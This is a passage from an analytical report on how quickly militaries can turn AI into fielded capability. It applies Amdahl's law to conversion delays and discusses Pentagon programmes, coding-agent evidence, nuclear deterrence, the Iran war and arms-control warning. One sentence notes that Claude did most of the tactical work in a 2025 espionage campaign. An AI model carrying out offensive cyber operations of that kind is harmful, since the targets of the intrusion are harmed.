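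The Pentagon set July 2026 as the deadline for initial demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry wrote on 18 August that it had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. They want more money for testing, which gives them a reason to stress the failure. Their claim also needs some qualification, because GenAI.mil had been running since December 2025 and some preparations for demonstrations were under way. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that officials had chosen 25 companies from 133 applications for a Swarm Forge event in Florida on 22–26 June. The article appeared three weeks before the event, so it is not evidence that the demonstrations took place or worked.

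Agent Network was at an earlier stage. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that it was unveiled on 25 June, with the first uses planned in military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Its testing and operational evaluation were still to come, according to Edwards (2026) in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The public record shows at most that one of the seven projects was in wide use by July, and that project required the least change to doctrine and training.

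Military exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI also risk budget cuts under the strategy. This should persuade commanders to try AI. But if reporting that an AI system failed could lose them funding, the strategy could repeat the mistake of the Apache squadrons, which won praise for their commitment to a tool that did not help them.

### Obstacles that Chinese writers describe

Ruzic argues that China has an easier time because the state directs commercial AI into military use, sets technical standards centrally and funds the effort whether or not there is a war. He admits that he infers this from visible indicators, since outsiders cannot see the internal workings of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). He also cites Wang Ronghui, who wrote in the army's newspaper, the PLA Daily, in 2023 and September 2025 about "dissipative warfare", a doctrine of wearing down an enemy's military,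 political and economic systems. Ruzic reads Wang as seeing the time that Western forces spend on human review and certification as an opening to attack.

Wang describes delays outside China. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, is a better guide to China's own. Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles by defence experts, who worried about collecting and managing military data, keeping networks connected in combat, and testing AI well enough to trust it. American officers make much the same complaints. Most of the articles predate the current language models, and authors who want more money for data and testing have a reason to dwell on the problems.

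Chinese military media have also criticised the PLA's officers for years. The slogan "five incapables" refers to commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy their troops or deal with the unexpected. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has had little chance to test its training in combat. Such an army may be drawn to AI that proposes decisions, but would gain least from it under Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory, because a commander who cannot judge a situation is poorly placed to notice when the AI's assessment is wrong.

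Experts disagree about whether China can spread the technology better than the United States. Steckler thinks China has invested in the mechanisms the United States lacks, while Ding has argued that China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them through its economy. Ding's evidence is civilian and may not apply to the military, because an army can order its units to adopt a tool in a way that a government cannot order every firm. But the Shadow drones also reached their squadrons by order, so ordering units to adopt a tool may not be enough to make them use it well.

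## Whether AI can do the specialised work itself

In most cases of slow adoption, people did the conversion work by hand. Supporters of the capability view can reply that AI will increasingly do it for them. An office that wants a language model to sort its reports needs connecting code, tidy files, security documents, test questions and a manual, and a frontier model can draft all of these. A model can also write a battle simulation, run it thousands of times and analyse the results. On this argument, conversion is largely software, analysis and simulation, and each new model can do more of its own conversion than the last. The gap could then shrink even if an army never gets better at adopting technology.

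The Army may train too few AI officers, as Steckler expects, but on this argument it could make up for the shortage by giving every connected unit a coding agent, a program that carries out long programming tasks by itself.

How much AI can narrow the gap by doing the specialised work depends on how much of the conversion time that work takes. For each conversion step, the table separates the work that models increasingly do from the things that can delay the step however good the model is.

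| Step | Work for a model | What the step still waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Scanning code, drafting security evidence | A signed contract, chips, an official who accepts the risk |
| Adaptation | Sorting and labelling files, writing search software | Permission from the data's owners, recordings of rare events |
| Integration | Writing and checking connections between systems | Specifications held on other networks, human approval of critical code |
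| Testing | Writing test cases, running simulations, analysing results | Test ranges, weather, live trials with ordinary users |
| Doctrine and training | Drafting manuals, building simulators, tutoring | Commanders' decisions, units' practice time |
| Production | Designing parts, programming machine tools | Factories, motors, batteries, explosives |

Some of the delay is by choice. An official can accept a risk in an afternoon, and a commander can shorten a training course. A better model may make these decisions easier to defend, but a person still has to make them.

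### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law describes how much faster a whole job gets when one part of it speeds up. The other parts take as long as before, so they limit the overall gain.

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work gets. If AI does half of a conversion ten times as fast, p is 0.5, s is 10, and the whole conversion goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI does nine tenths of it at that speed, the whole conversion goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would make the conversion only 2 times as fast in the first case and 10 times as fast in the second, so giving AI another step usually helps more than using a faster model.

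The invented army that wanted a model to sort its intelligence reports had a 15-month gap. Adaptation and integration overlapped and together took 5 of those months. If AI does both ten times as fast, p is one third and the gap falls to 10.5 months. If AI also halves the time for access and testing, the gap falls to 8.5 months. Faster testing doesn't shorten the gap, because the analysts' six months of training run alongside it.

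The law treats the rest of the job as fixed, but an organisation can change it. When software costs almost nothing to write, an office can try a tool for a week and throw it away, without the planning that an expensive purchase requires.

### Evidence from civilian programming

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and the company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

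These figures come from the company that sells the product. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses the eightfold figure to calculate that coding agents alone more than double the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him.

Anthropic also describes a gain that Amdahl's law leaves out. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 repairs that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Few managers would have given anyone four years to do this, so the AI did work that would otherwise not have been done. The Army's software spans decades and probably needs many repairs of this kind.

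AI has sped up the writing of code, so the delay has moved to the people who check it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, and that the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Claude now reviews proposed changes as well, and Anthropic calculated that these reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. At that rate, Claude could help human reviewers check the code of a targeting system but could not replace them.

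The best evidence on what happens after code is written comes from a study by economists, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compares those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table adds up the effects of three generations of tools: automatic completion of lines, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

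| Output per developer | Level after adopting AI (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people still having to review the code and launch the product. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25. That is close to 0, the value assumed in Amdahl's law, at which no amount of extra code could make up for missing human work. In four app stores, they found more new apps but no rise in total use during the first three months after launch.

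This study is closer to the military question than Anthropic's figures because a fielded capability requires finished software that units use, and extra code is of little use until then. Anthropic is also an unusually easy place to speed up work, because it has the newest models before anyone else, its engineers are the users, and it needs nobody's permission to change its own programs. Even the GitHub developers faced fewer obstacles than a military programme office, since most of them can publish a release without a security approval or a field test.

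The 30% figure may be too low a guide for the future. It leaves out agents that work alone, because they cannot publish releases themselves. Each release may also contain more than it used to. The data end in December 2025, and the effect of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had risen sharply after a better model came out that autumn. The study also leaves out software that organisations write for internal use, which much military software resembles. An army can order its staff to use a new program, so it does not have to find customers as the maker of a phone application does.

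### Military software

In a February 2026 call for bids, Pentagon officials wrote that the department's developers lacked standard access to AI coding tools that are common in business, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for ‘tens of thousands’ of users*. They wanted products that would also run on networks cut off from the internet. AI tools can therefore speed up conversion on a military network only after they have gone through the access step there. The official who told Vincent that Claude worked much faster at home than government systems did was describing the same obstacle.

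The Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect on 8 September. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that it directs the department to use AI to modernise software and deliver it faster, but classes AI-written code as "unverified input". Such code gets the same security tests as any other, and a person must approve changes that affect safety or security. Programmers must record which models and data they used, and may not put unpublished military code into tools that the Pentagon has not approved. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* adds that code written on a less sensitive network must still meet the rules of the more sensitive network where it will run. These precautions are sensible, and they preserve the human review that now slows Anthropic down.

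It is not publicly known whether coding agents work on Maven itself. CSIS considers it possible, but neither the government nor its contractors have explicitly said so. CSIS points to Emil Michael's March 2026 remark that Claude had "a good use case on coding", which suggests interest at most.

The gains are easier to see for small tools. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* quotes Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, as saying that his team built an agent in a tent at Fort Campbell that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Another tool cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Hetrick chose the examples, and he stressed that his team has to live with units and recruit users to spread each tool. TechRadar reported that the custom agents on GenAI.mil, which staff built in under five weeks,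 ran about 180,000 sessions a week. With more than 103,000 agents, that is fewer than two sessions each per week, so most of them were probably experiments, and output grew much faster than use, as it did on GitHub.

Larger systems face an obstacle that Ryan McLean, the former Maven programme lead, described for the Modern War Institute. He says integration is a coordination problem, not one caused by technology or money. He rejects the idea of uploading a PDF of a military standard to GenAI.mil and asking for a version that software can read. A model can draft one, but engineers on two systems need the same authoritative version, and an office has to publish and maintain it. If the Pentagon did that, coding agents could write many of the connections quickly, so AI would ease McLean's reform and also become more valuable because of it.

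A War on the Rocks article argues that the benefits of faster programming will be uneven. Crewed ships and aircraft need extensive safety checks, so faster programming will do little for them directly, while small unmanned systems with lighter checks can improve repeatedly. As a remedy, the article proposes a sealed area on board where engineers can try new programs on live data without touching the controls.

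### Security paperwork and other human steps

The Army's Project Gatekeeper aims to speed up the access step. Companies that want an authority to operate connect their software to the Army's automated checks and pay for frontier models to analyse the code and write the supporting evidence. Officials still decide whether to accept the risk, and a company still has to find a unit that wants its product, according to MeriTalk's *Army’s Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval*. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the platform opened on 23 October and that the frontier models would follow later. The Army has published no approval times from it. CSET's *Outpaced*, a Georgetown University report published in August, gives reason for caution because it finds that the approval process remains a major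 barrier despite decades of reform.

Steps that depend on people can also get shorter. The agency that runs background checks for security clearances says AI is cutting them from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official explained that AI makes many tiny decisions and passes the result to a person. If this is true of the whole clearance process, it would remove one of the longest waits for engineers who work on classified data. However, the claim comes from the agency itself and may describe only part of the process.

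AI brings a smaller gain in drafting doctrine manuals, which was never the slowest part of changing how units fight. The U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* compares AI to a resourceful young officer who can help experts cut corners, and suggests that the time saved may amount to "shaving at the margins".

### Simulated training and test data

AI could help most where real data is scarce, if it could generate substitute data. A model can write thousands of variations on a scenario and label them correctly, because it generated the contents that the labels describe. Ender's Foundry, the simulation project in the Department of War's January strategy, is meant to feed results back to developers and units, but the Pentagon has not published any results. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) mentions that DARPA, the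 Pentagon's research agency, is also working on transferring autonomous behaviour from simulation to real machines.

How well simulation can substitute for real-world evidence depends on what is being simulated. A simulated computer network runs real software, so an attack that works there has a fair chance of working on a real network with the same set-up. Engineers know enough physics to simulate a missile's flight, though less accurately in rain or smoke. A simulated war is the weakest substitute, because generating more battles does not correct the designers' assumptions about the enemy. It is therefore safer to use simulation to shorten live trials than to replace evidence from real opponents.

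### How much of the gap this could remove

The next table applies Amdahl's law to four cases. The values of p are rough judgements and not measurements, and s is 10 throughout.

| Use | Share of time AI could speed up (p) | Speed-up | Limit with infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support, first system in peacetime | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Cyber operations, ordinary networks | 0.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
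| Cyber operations, isolated military system | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Drones, a new fleet in peacetime | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

For decision support, AI could plausibly cut a year-long conversion to six or seven months. If officials came to rely on AI-written evidence for most of their reviews, p might reach 0.7 and the conversion would take about four and a half months. The best sign of a speed-up would be a shorter time between a company's application and daily use by ordinary units, for instance if Gatekeeper cut approvals from months to weeks and users adopted the tools just as quickly. Growing numbers of agents or lines of code would not be evidence of a speed-up.

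In cyber operations, AI can already do much of the work it could take over from people, since Claude did most of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign. On ordinary networks, the work left for people is mostly deciding on targets and risks. For an isolated military system, AI could speed up building a practice copy, but only after somebody had obtained the intelligence needed to make it. Attackers writing reliable code for unfamiliar industrial or military equipment within days of entering a network would be evidence of a further change.

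How much time AI could save on drones depends on whether the aircraft already exist. Engineers can retrain and update the guidance software of an existing fleet within weeks, and coding agents might cut that to days. A new fleet also needs motors, batteries and pilots, so AI would shorten a two-year programme by only about two months. It would save much more if simulation could replace most test flights and onboard software could replace most pilots. There would be evidence for this if an army approved guidance software trained mainly in simulation after a handful of flights, and the software then performed as well at the front as it had in the simulator.

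## From fielded systems to decisive effect

An army that has finished every conversion step, with or without AI's help, has a fielded capability, but that capability may still not be decisive. Opponents change how they fight, as Ukrainian units did when they responded to jamming by controlling drones through fibre-optic cable. Missiles and drones can run out faster than factories replace them. A government can lose most of its ships and aircraft and still refuse its attacker's terms.

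Weisiger applies these familiar limits to AGI, which he expects to make better decisions than people and make them faster. He then asks what each advantage could achieve on the battlefield, and what political gains a battlefield victory could bring.

### What intelligence and speed can win

Better decisions win less than one might expect because the enemy is deciding too. A competent opponent avoids being predictable, if necessary by choosing at random, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a good share of its fights. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south and the defender can cover only one of them. The attack succeeds 90% of the time where the defender is absent and 10% of the time where the defender is waiting. If the defender tosses a coin, the attacker's chance of success is the same whichever side it picks:

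0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, but if French and British generals had noticed sooner, they could have sent forces to the Ardennes and cut the attackers off. An AGI might have found the best available plan, but that plan would still have been a gamble. Similarly, in a smaller battle against troops who spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time, an AGI could find the way through with the fewest losses, but the attacker would still lose lives and equipment. Weisiger also expects a military AGI to have blind spots, as current models do, and expects enemies to look for them.

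Speed might give a larger advantage, since swarms of drones could overwhelm a local defence and constant surveillance could make hiding impossible. But each side would mainly target whatever gave the other a large advantage, and between equal opponents firepower is so heavy that no system survives for long. The army with AGI would have to replace its machines constantly, so the rate of supply would limit its advantage. Weisiger adds that AI well short of AGI already provides many of the benefits of speed, so he expects AGI to widen the gap between modern and backward armies more than the gap between two modern ones.

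Even complete military victory may not achieve the political goal. The United States did not lack military capacity in Afghanistan or Iraq, but could not impose the government it wanted in either. Weisiger doubts that better propaganda would have helped, because no wording persuades people to act against their core interests. People who suspect that a machine wrote every friendly message may resist harder. He concludes that reaching AGI first would bring a real but limited advantage, and that states have little reason to fight a preventive war over AGI unless their leaders believe more dramatic claims about it.

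### Superiority in many fields at once

Past wars were decided by an advantage in a few fields, but AGI might bring an advantage in nearly all of them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior security officials, notes that frontier models have tended to improve in mathematics, coding, writing and other skills together. If that continues, whoever reaches one important threshold first will reach many first. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, argues that the defence systems the United States now plans to buy cannot by themselves protect it against AI-enabled threats. Jason Pruet worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent.

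The coin-toss example shows where the reply succeeds, because better weapons can improve an attacker's odds even though greater intelligence cannot help it predict the coin toss. If new weapons raise its chances to 95% against an empty sector and 70% against a defended one, it wins 82.5% of the time. Fast sensors also help, because the coin hides the defender's choice only until the troops move. An attacker that sees them move and can still change direction will always strike the empty sector and win 90% of the time, even with its old weapons. Weisiger considers intelligence and speed separately, which understates their possible combined effect.

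The reply is weaker against the rest of his argument. Somebody has to build those weapons and sensors in large numbers, and the defender can build some in the meantime. In 2003 the United States was superior to Iraq in almost every field of conventional war and defeated its army within weeks, yet Weisiger cites the war as a political failure. One can answer that a superintelligence would also be superior at governing and persuading. James Fearon, in the volume with Kreps and colleagues, compares such arguments to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. Somebody who may assume any power consistent with physics can win every argument, but the assumption is no use for making policy because it implies that no defence would be worth building.

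### What a decisive weapon would have to overcome

Fearon mainly argues that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, size and strength mattered most in great-power conflict. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids the risk it is willing to run, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. A swarm of excellent drones does not change this as long as the state under attack can still destroy some of the attacker's cities.

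Against a nuclear power, a decisive weapon has to take away the ability to retaliate. Carnegie Endowment scholars Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy said in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez that whether AI could do this is the most important question about AI and global security, ahead of its economic and conventional military effects.

**A disarming cyber strike.** The attacker could try to cut a government off from its nuclear forces or damage the weapons. Fearon observes that lost communications come back, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. That requires aircraft and missiles already in position, as well as the long work of getting code into isolated networks. The defender can isolate its systems more strictly, issue random codes on paper, and give orders in advance, as British prime ministers do in sealed letters carried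 on the country's missile submarines. The attacker's leaders would have to trust code never tested on the real system, and they could not easily tell whether the enemy had lost control of its weapons or was waiting to use them.

The threat of such attacks also works against the attacker, because a state that suspects intruders in its networks cannot tell sabotage from an ordinary fault and so has less confidence in any complicated operation. Fearon thinks this could mildly favour peace if both sides were equally affected. He is less comfortable with the case in which only one side can clean its own networks while disabling the enemy's command systems. That side's conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least for a while, but he does not know whether this case is realistic.

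Submarines are the hardest part of finding every nuclear weapon. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea detection ten times as fast. After ten years at that rate, the science in 2040 would be where it would otherwise be expected in 2130, about fifty years after the last of America's planned Columbia-class submarines is due to retire. Their example has some basis in current research. Better superconductors could be used to make sensors that detect a hull's magnetic trace, and generative AI shows promise in the search for such materials, though the researchers report no confirmed breakthrough.

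Even an attacker that knew how to detect submarines would have to manufacture the sensors, spread them across oceans, keep them running and connect them to weapons that could hit every submarine at nearly the same moment. It would need to do the same for mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining so many sensor readings may be beyond any computer once the defender adds enough decoys. Such limits usually apply to exact solutions, and an approximate answer might be enough for many military purposes, but not for this one, because a single missed submarine can destroy several cities.

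States can also evade better sensors. Andrew Lim, a colleague quoted by Fearon, suggests that missile submarines could patrol Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that it might leave on the seabed. A desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory in advance, and Ukraine has shown with drones that weapons can be smuggled deep into Russia.

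A missile shield would not have to be perfect if a first strike had already destroyed most of the missiles. This is the most serious form of the argument from many advantages, and a formula shows its force. Let *N* be the number of missiles, *a* the chance that a missile survives the strike, *b* the chance that its crew can still launch it after a cyberattack, and *c* the chance that it gets through the shield. If the chances are independent, then

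chance that no missile arrives = (1 − *a* × *b* × *c*)^*N*

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Attacker's means | Missiles | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Strike that destroys 95% | 200 | Practically zero |
| The same strike, and a shield that stops 90% | 200 | 37% |
| The same strike and shield, and a cyberattack that prevents 80% of launches | 200 | 82% |
| All three, after the defender doubles its missiles | 400 | 67% |

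Three imperfect weapons combined do far more than any one of them could alone. Even so, in the best case for the attacker, it has almost a one in five chance of losing at least one city. The estimate would also be useless in practice, because nobody can rehearse the operation and a single shared fault could let many missiles through at once. Fearon expects the defender to turn to weapons that avoid the shield, such as hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably.

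A weapon that cannot disarm an enemy can still be dangerous. Fearon expects any improvement in first-strike forces to set off an arms race, and thinks the risk would be greatest in a crisis in which each side feared the other was about to strike. Lalwani and Winter-Levy also warn of riskier nuclear postures and very short response times.

**Swarms that overwhelm defences.** Swarms need the factories, motors and pilots described in the previous sections. Fearon adds that once a design works, each part of the organisation still has to settle thousands of details, and the people involved have conflicting interests and information that others lack. An army would also have to get short-range drones close enough to their targets, and its commanders would have to trust the swarm near their own troops when the enemy jams its communications.

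How much fielded systems achieve depends heavily on the opponent. Early and skilful use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, which had no nuclear protection, whereas in Ukraine drones have mostly helped to stop Russian advances. Fearon guesses that AGI would generally favour the defence, since attackers have to cross open ground under surveillance. His exception is a quick seizure of territory, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan that began by disabling US forces nearby. Defenders can take longer than the first week of a war to adapt. He recommends protecting conventional missiles as states protect nuclear ones, by dispersing them among submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report, Burdette et al. (2026) advise US forces to use AI to deceive the enemy, operate in large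 numbers, resist cyberattack and support "mission command", in which junior leaders act on their commander's intent without waiting for orders.

**Superhuman planning.** Pruet and colleagues explain how a small advantage in planning might suddenly become a large one. A defender might leave a supply depot almost unguarded. Taking it helps the attacker for five moves, but on the sixth the defender cuts the attacker's supply line. A planner who can reliably see only five moves ahead takes the depot, and one who can see six does not. Once one side can see far enough ahead to recognize such traps and the other cannot, the first can set traps that the second cannot avoid.

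Planning several moves ahead works better in chess, where both players see every piece. If a planner predicts each move in a war correctly 80% of the time, a six-move forecast is right only 26% of the time, compared with 74% if each prediction is 95% reliable. Much of that improvement would have to come from better information about the enemy, and models in the WARBENCH tests coped badly with contradictory reports. Pruet and colleagues allow for such noise in their definition of planning depth. Fearon further objects that some wars have no precedent to supply test data, so nobody could tell a better forecast from a misleading one for those wars.

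Such a planner would need current data on both armies, and it would need units that could carry out its orders in time. Commanders would also have to obey orders whose purpose becomes clear only several moves later. At first, a brilliant plan could look like a serious mistake, and an officer who had seen the software make mistakes would have good reason to hesitate.

### What the Iran campaign achieved

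The war with Iran is a useful case because the United States was far ahead in almost every conventional field and used a frontier model in its main targeting system. When a ceasefire began on 8 April 2026, Hegseth called the campaign "a historic and overwhelming victory on the battlefield", according to KIOS's *What has the U.S. war with Iran accomplished?* (2026). President Trump had set broader aims. The table combines details from Deccan Herald's *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* with verdicts from The Indian Express' *What Trump achieved and failed to achieve in the Iran war*. Both articles date from June and draw on the same Reuters analysis.

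| Aim | Situation in June 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy Iran's missiles | After a month, a third destroyed and perhaps another third damaged, destroyed or buried; Iran still fired on Kuwait, Bahrain and Israel in June | Partly met |
| Weaken its conventional forces | 161 naval ships and 82% of air defences destroyed, by the US military's count; the air force no longer flying | Met |
| Prevent a nuclear weapon | US intelligence still estimated that Iran could build one in under a year, as it had after the strikes of June 2025 | Not met |
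| Cut off allied armed groups | Weaker, but largely because of events before the war | Partly met |
| Change the regime | Supreme Leader killed on the first day; his son succeeded him | Not met |

Iran also gained a form of pressure it had not used before the war. Despite losing 161 ships, it used speedboats, mines, drones and missile boats to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas passes.

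The war has not ended, so these verdicts could change. Fighting resumed on 8 July, and in November the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports and Trump was considering new strikes. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) reported that the unsettled issues included Iran's enriched uranium and access for inspectors.

Iran's uranium also bears on whether AI could find a rival's hidden weapons. International inspectors cannot verify the state or location of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that the United States has not learned everything it wants to know from its sensors and software. US intelligence may know more than it admits, and containers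 of uranium are easier to hide than missile launchers, which have to move and communicate. Still, Iran has kept at least the inspectors from finding its most important nuclear material, even though the United States largely controlled its skies.

The campaign is evidence against the view that broad superiority and fast targeting are enough for a decisive effect. It is much weaker evidence about AI's own contribution, because nobody can compare it with the same campaign fought without Maven, which might have needed more staff or taken longer to weaken Iran's forces. The United States also chose not to send an army to overthrow Iran's government, so political limits explain part of the result. Supporters of the capability view can argue that a much more capable AI might have foreseen the closure of the strait and proposed a different strategy, but the US government would still have had to choose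 that strategy over its own.

### The slower route through science and industry

AI could change the balance of power without producing a decisive weapon. Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose technologies and economic strength have often mattered more than particular weapons. The marine chronometer, a clock made for merchant ships, let sailors find their longitude and brought distant coasts within reach of European navies. Steamships and quinine extended European military power further. The Haber-Bosch process let Germany make nitrogen compounds from air, so its explosives industry depended less on imported saltpetre.

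AI might work in the same way by speeding up research. Pruet and colleagues compare the Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing, about $140 billion in 2025, with the hundreds of billions that American technology companies were spending that year on data centres and other AI infrastructure. Governments could gain a research tool as large as their entire defence research effort, funded by private companies. Its usefulness is uncertain. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, while the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science by helping researchers make good predictions from wrong theories. In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues found that the case for acceleration was growing stronger but that few measurements supported it. Their employer sells the models,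 though their paper discusses the uncertainty more than the potential benefits.

The route need not be very slow. The paper cites a model by the research organisation Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles within three years if AGI needs no more than 2,500 times the computing power of the largest training run so far. If one country alone achieved such growth while its rival grew by 3% a year, the ratio of its economy to the rival's would be 1.8 times as high after three years. The faster-growing country could then buy more ships, missiles and research with the same share of its income, although shipyards would still need years to deliver the ships.

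Computing power might become a basic resource, as oil did. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how much AI output a country can sustain and how long its government would need to redirect that capacity in an emergency. That redirection time is, in effect, a conversion gap for a whole economy. A country with many privately owned data centres could lead in AI output but take longer than others to redirect it.

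Fearon accepts that AGI's greatest military effect may come from making the defence industry more productive, but he expects the gains to depend on solving political and organisational problems that have little to do with AI. He also denies that growth would let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival, however much richer it was. If he is right, this slower economic route to military power would decide who wins disputed territory, who can arm allies, and who can afford a long war, but it would have little effect on whether nuclear powers survive.

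A gradual shift also gives governments an excuse to wait. In a commentary of the same title on OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, Laird (2026) highlights the paper's idea of "false stability". While nobody knows what AI will do, expensive preparation looks premature. If a new capability then arrives suddenly, leaders have to respond in a crisis.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) proposes a way to prepare for AGI without knowing what it will bring. Frelinger and Mueller think it is dangerous to believe that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because that belief drives an all-out race. Their strategy borrows from measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop counters to a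 rival's AI-enabled forces as those forces evolve, without trying either to win the race or to slow it down.

This fits Weisiger's expectation that every innovation prompts a counter-innovation, and it would remain useful even if counters arrived more slowly than he expects. Its weakness is that dispersed launchers, decoys and stocks of interceptors take years to build, so a state would have to pay for many of them before it knew which threat it faced.

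## Whether the gap would give other states usable warning

A government can put off paying for dispersed launchers, decoys and interceptors only if it will see a rival's new capability coming early enough to build them. Nuclear arms control has struggled to provide such warning since 1946, and its history is the best available guide to what usable warning requires.

### Danger signals and breakout time

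In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study how the world might control atomic energy. Five consultants to the committee, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They looked for a plan that would give "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" early enough for other nations to act.

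Such signals were hard to find because a civilian power programme and a bomb programme share most of their steps. An inspector who finds a reactor has to guess what its owner intends. The consultants therefore rejected a system that relied on inspection alone. In a passage reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they cite an estimate that a single uranium-separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual people as well as accounts and instruments.

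The consultants' alternative was to give an international authority sole control of uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production. A nation that opened a mine would then be in violation, and nobody would have to prove its motive. This could work because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. Nations could keep power reactors whose fuel was unsuitable for bombs, and the consultants estimated that a state diverting that fuel would need two or three years to make a few weapons. They also wanted to spread the authority's plants over several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would still have plants of their own and could respond.

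Governments never adopted the plan, and some of its sponsors had overestimated how long other countries would need to build a bomb. In March 1946, Acheson's committee seriously doubted that any nation other than Britain and Canada could build atomic weapons within five years. The Soviet Union tested one 41 months later, in August 1949. It had spies in the American project and had started its own programme during the war, so it had already begun much of the work that the committee expected to take years.

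The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers, known by its initials as the JCPOA, put a number on warning. Its negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which is the time a state would need to produce enough material for one weapon after deciding to do so. JINSA (2022), an American advocacy institute, puts the amount at a minimum of 20 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. Enrichment is measurable work, so the time follows from simple arithmetic:

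breakout time = work needed ÷ (number of machines × work per machine per year)

According to the Washington Institute, an American research organisation, it takes about 5,000 units of work to turn natural uranium into enough material for one bomb, and Iran's basic centrifuges each did up to one unit a year. With the 9,000 machines then running, Iran would have needed 5,000 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 0.56 years, or nearly seven months. Its stock of partly enriched uranium cut that to about three. The agreement let Iran enrich with only 5,060 machines and keep only 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium:

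5,000 ÷ 5,060 ≈ 1 year

Iran's stock of enriched uranium would somewhat shorten the time it needed to make enough material for a bomb, and centrifuges running below their best rate would lengthen it. American negotiators had been told to get that time to a year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

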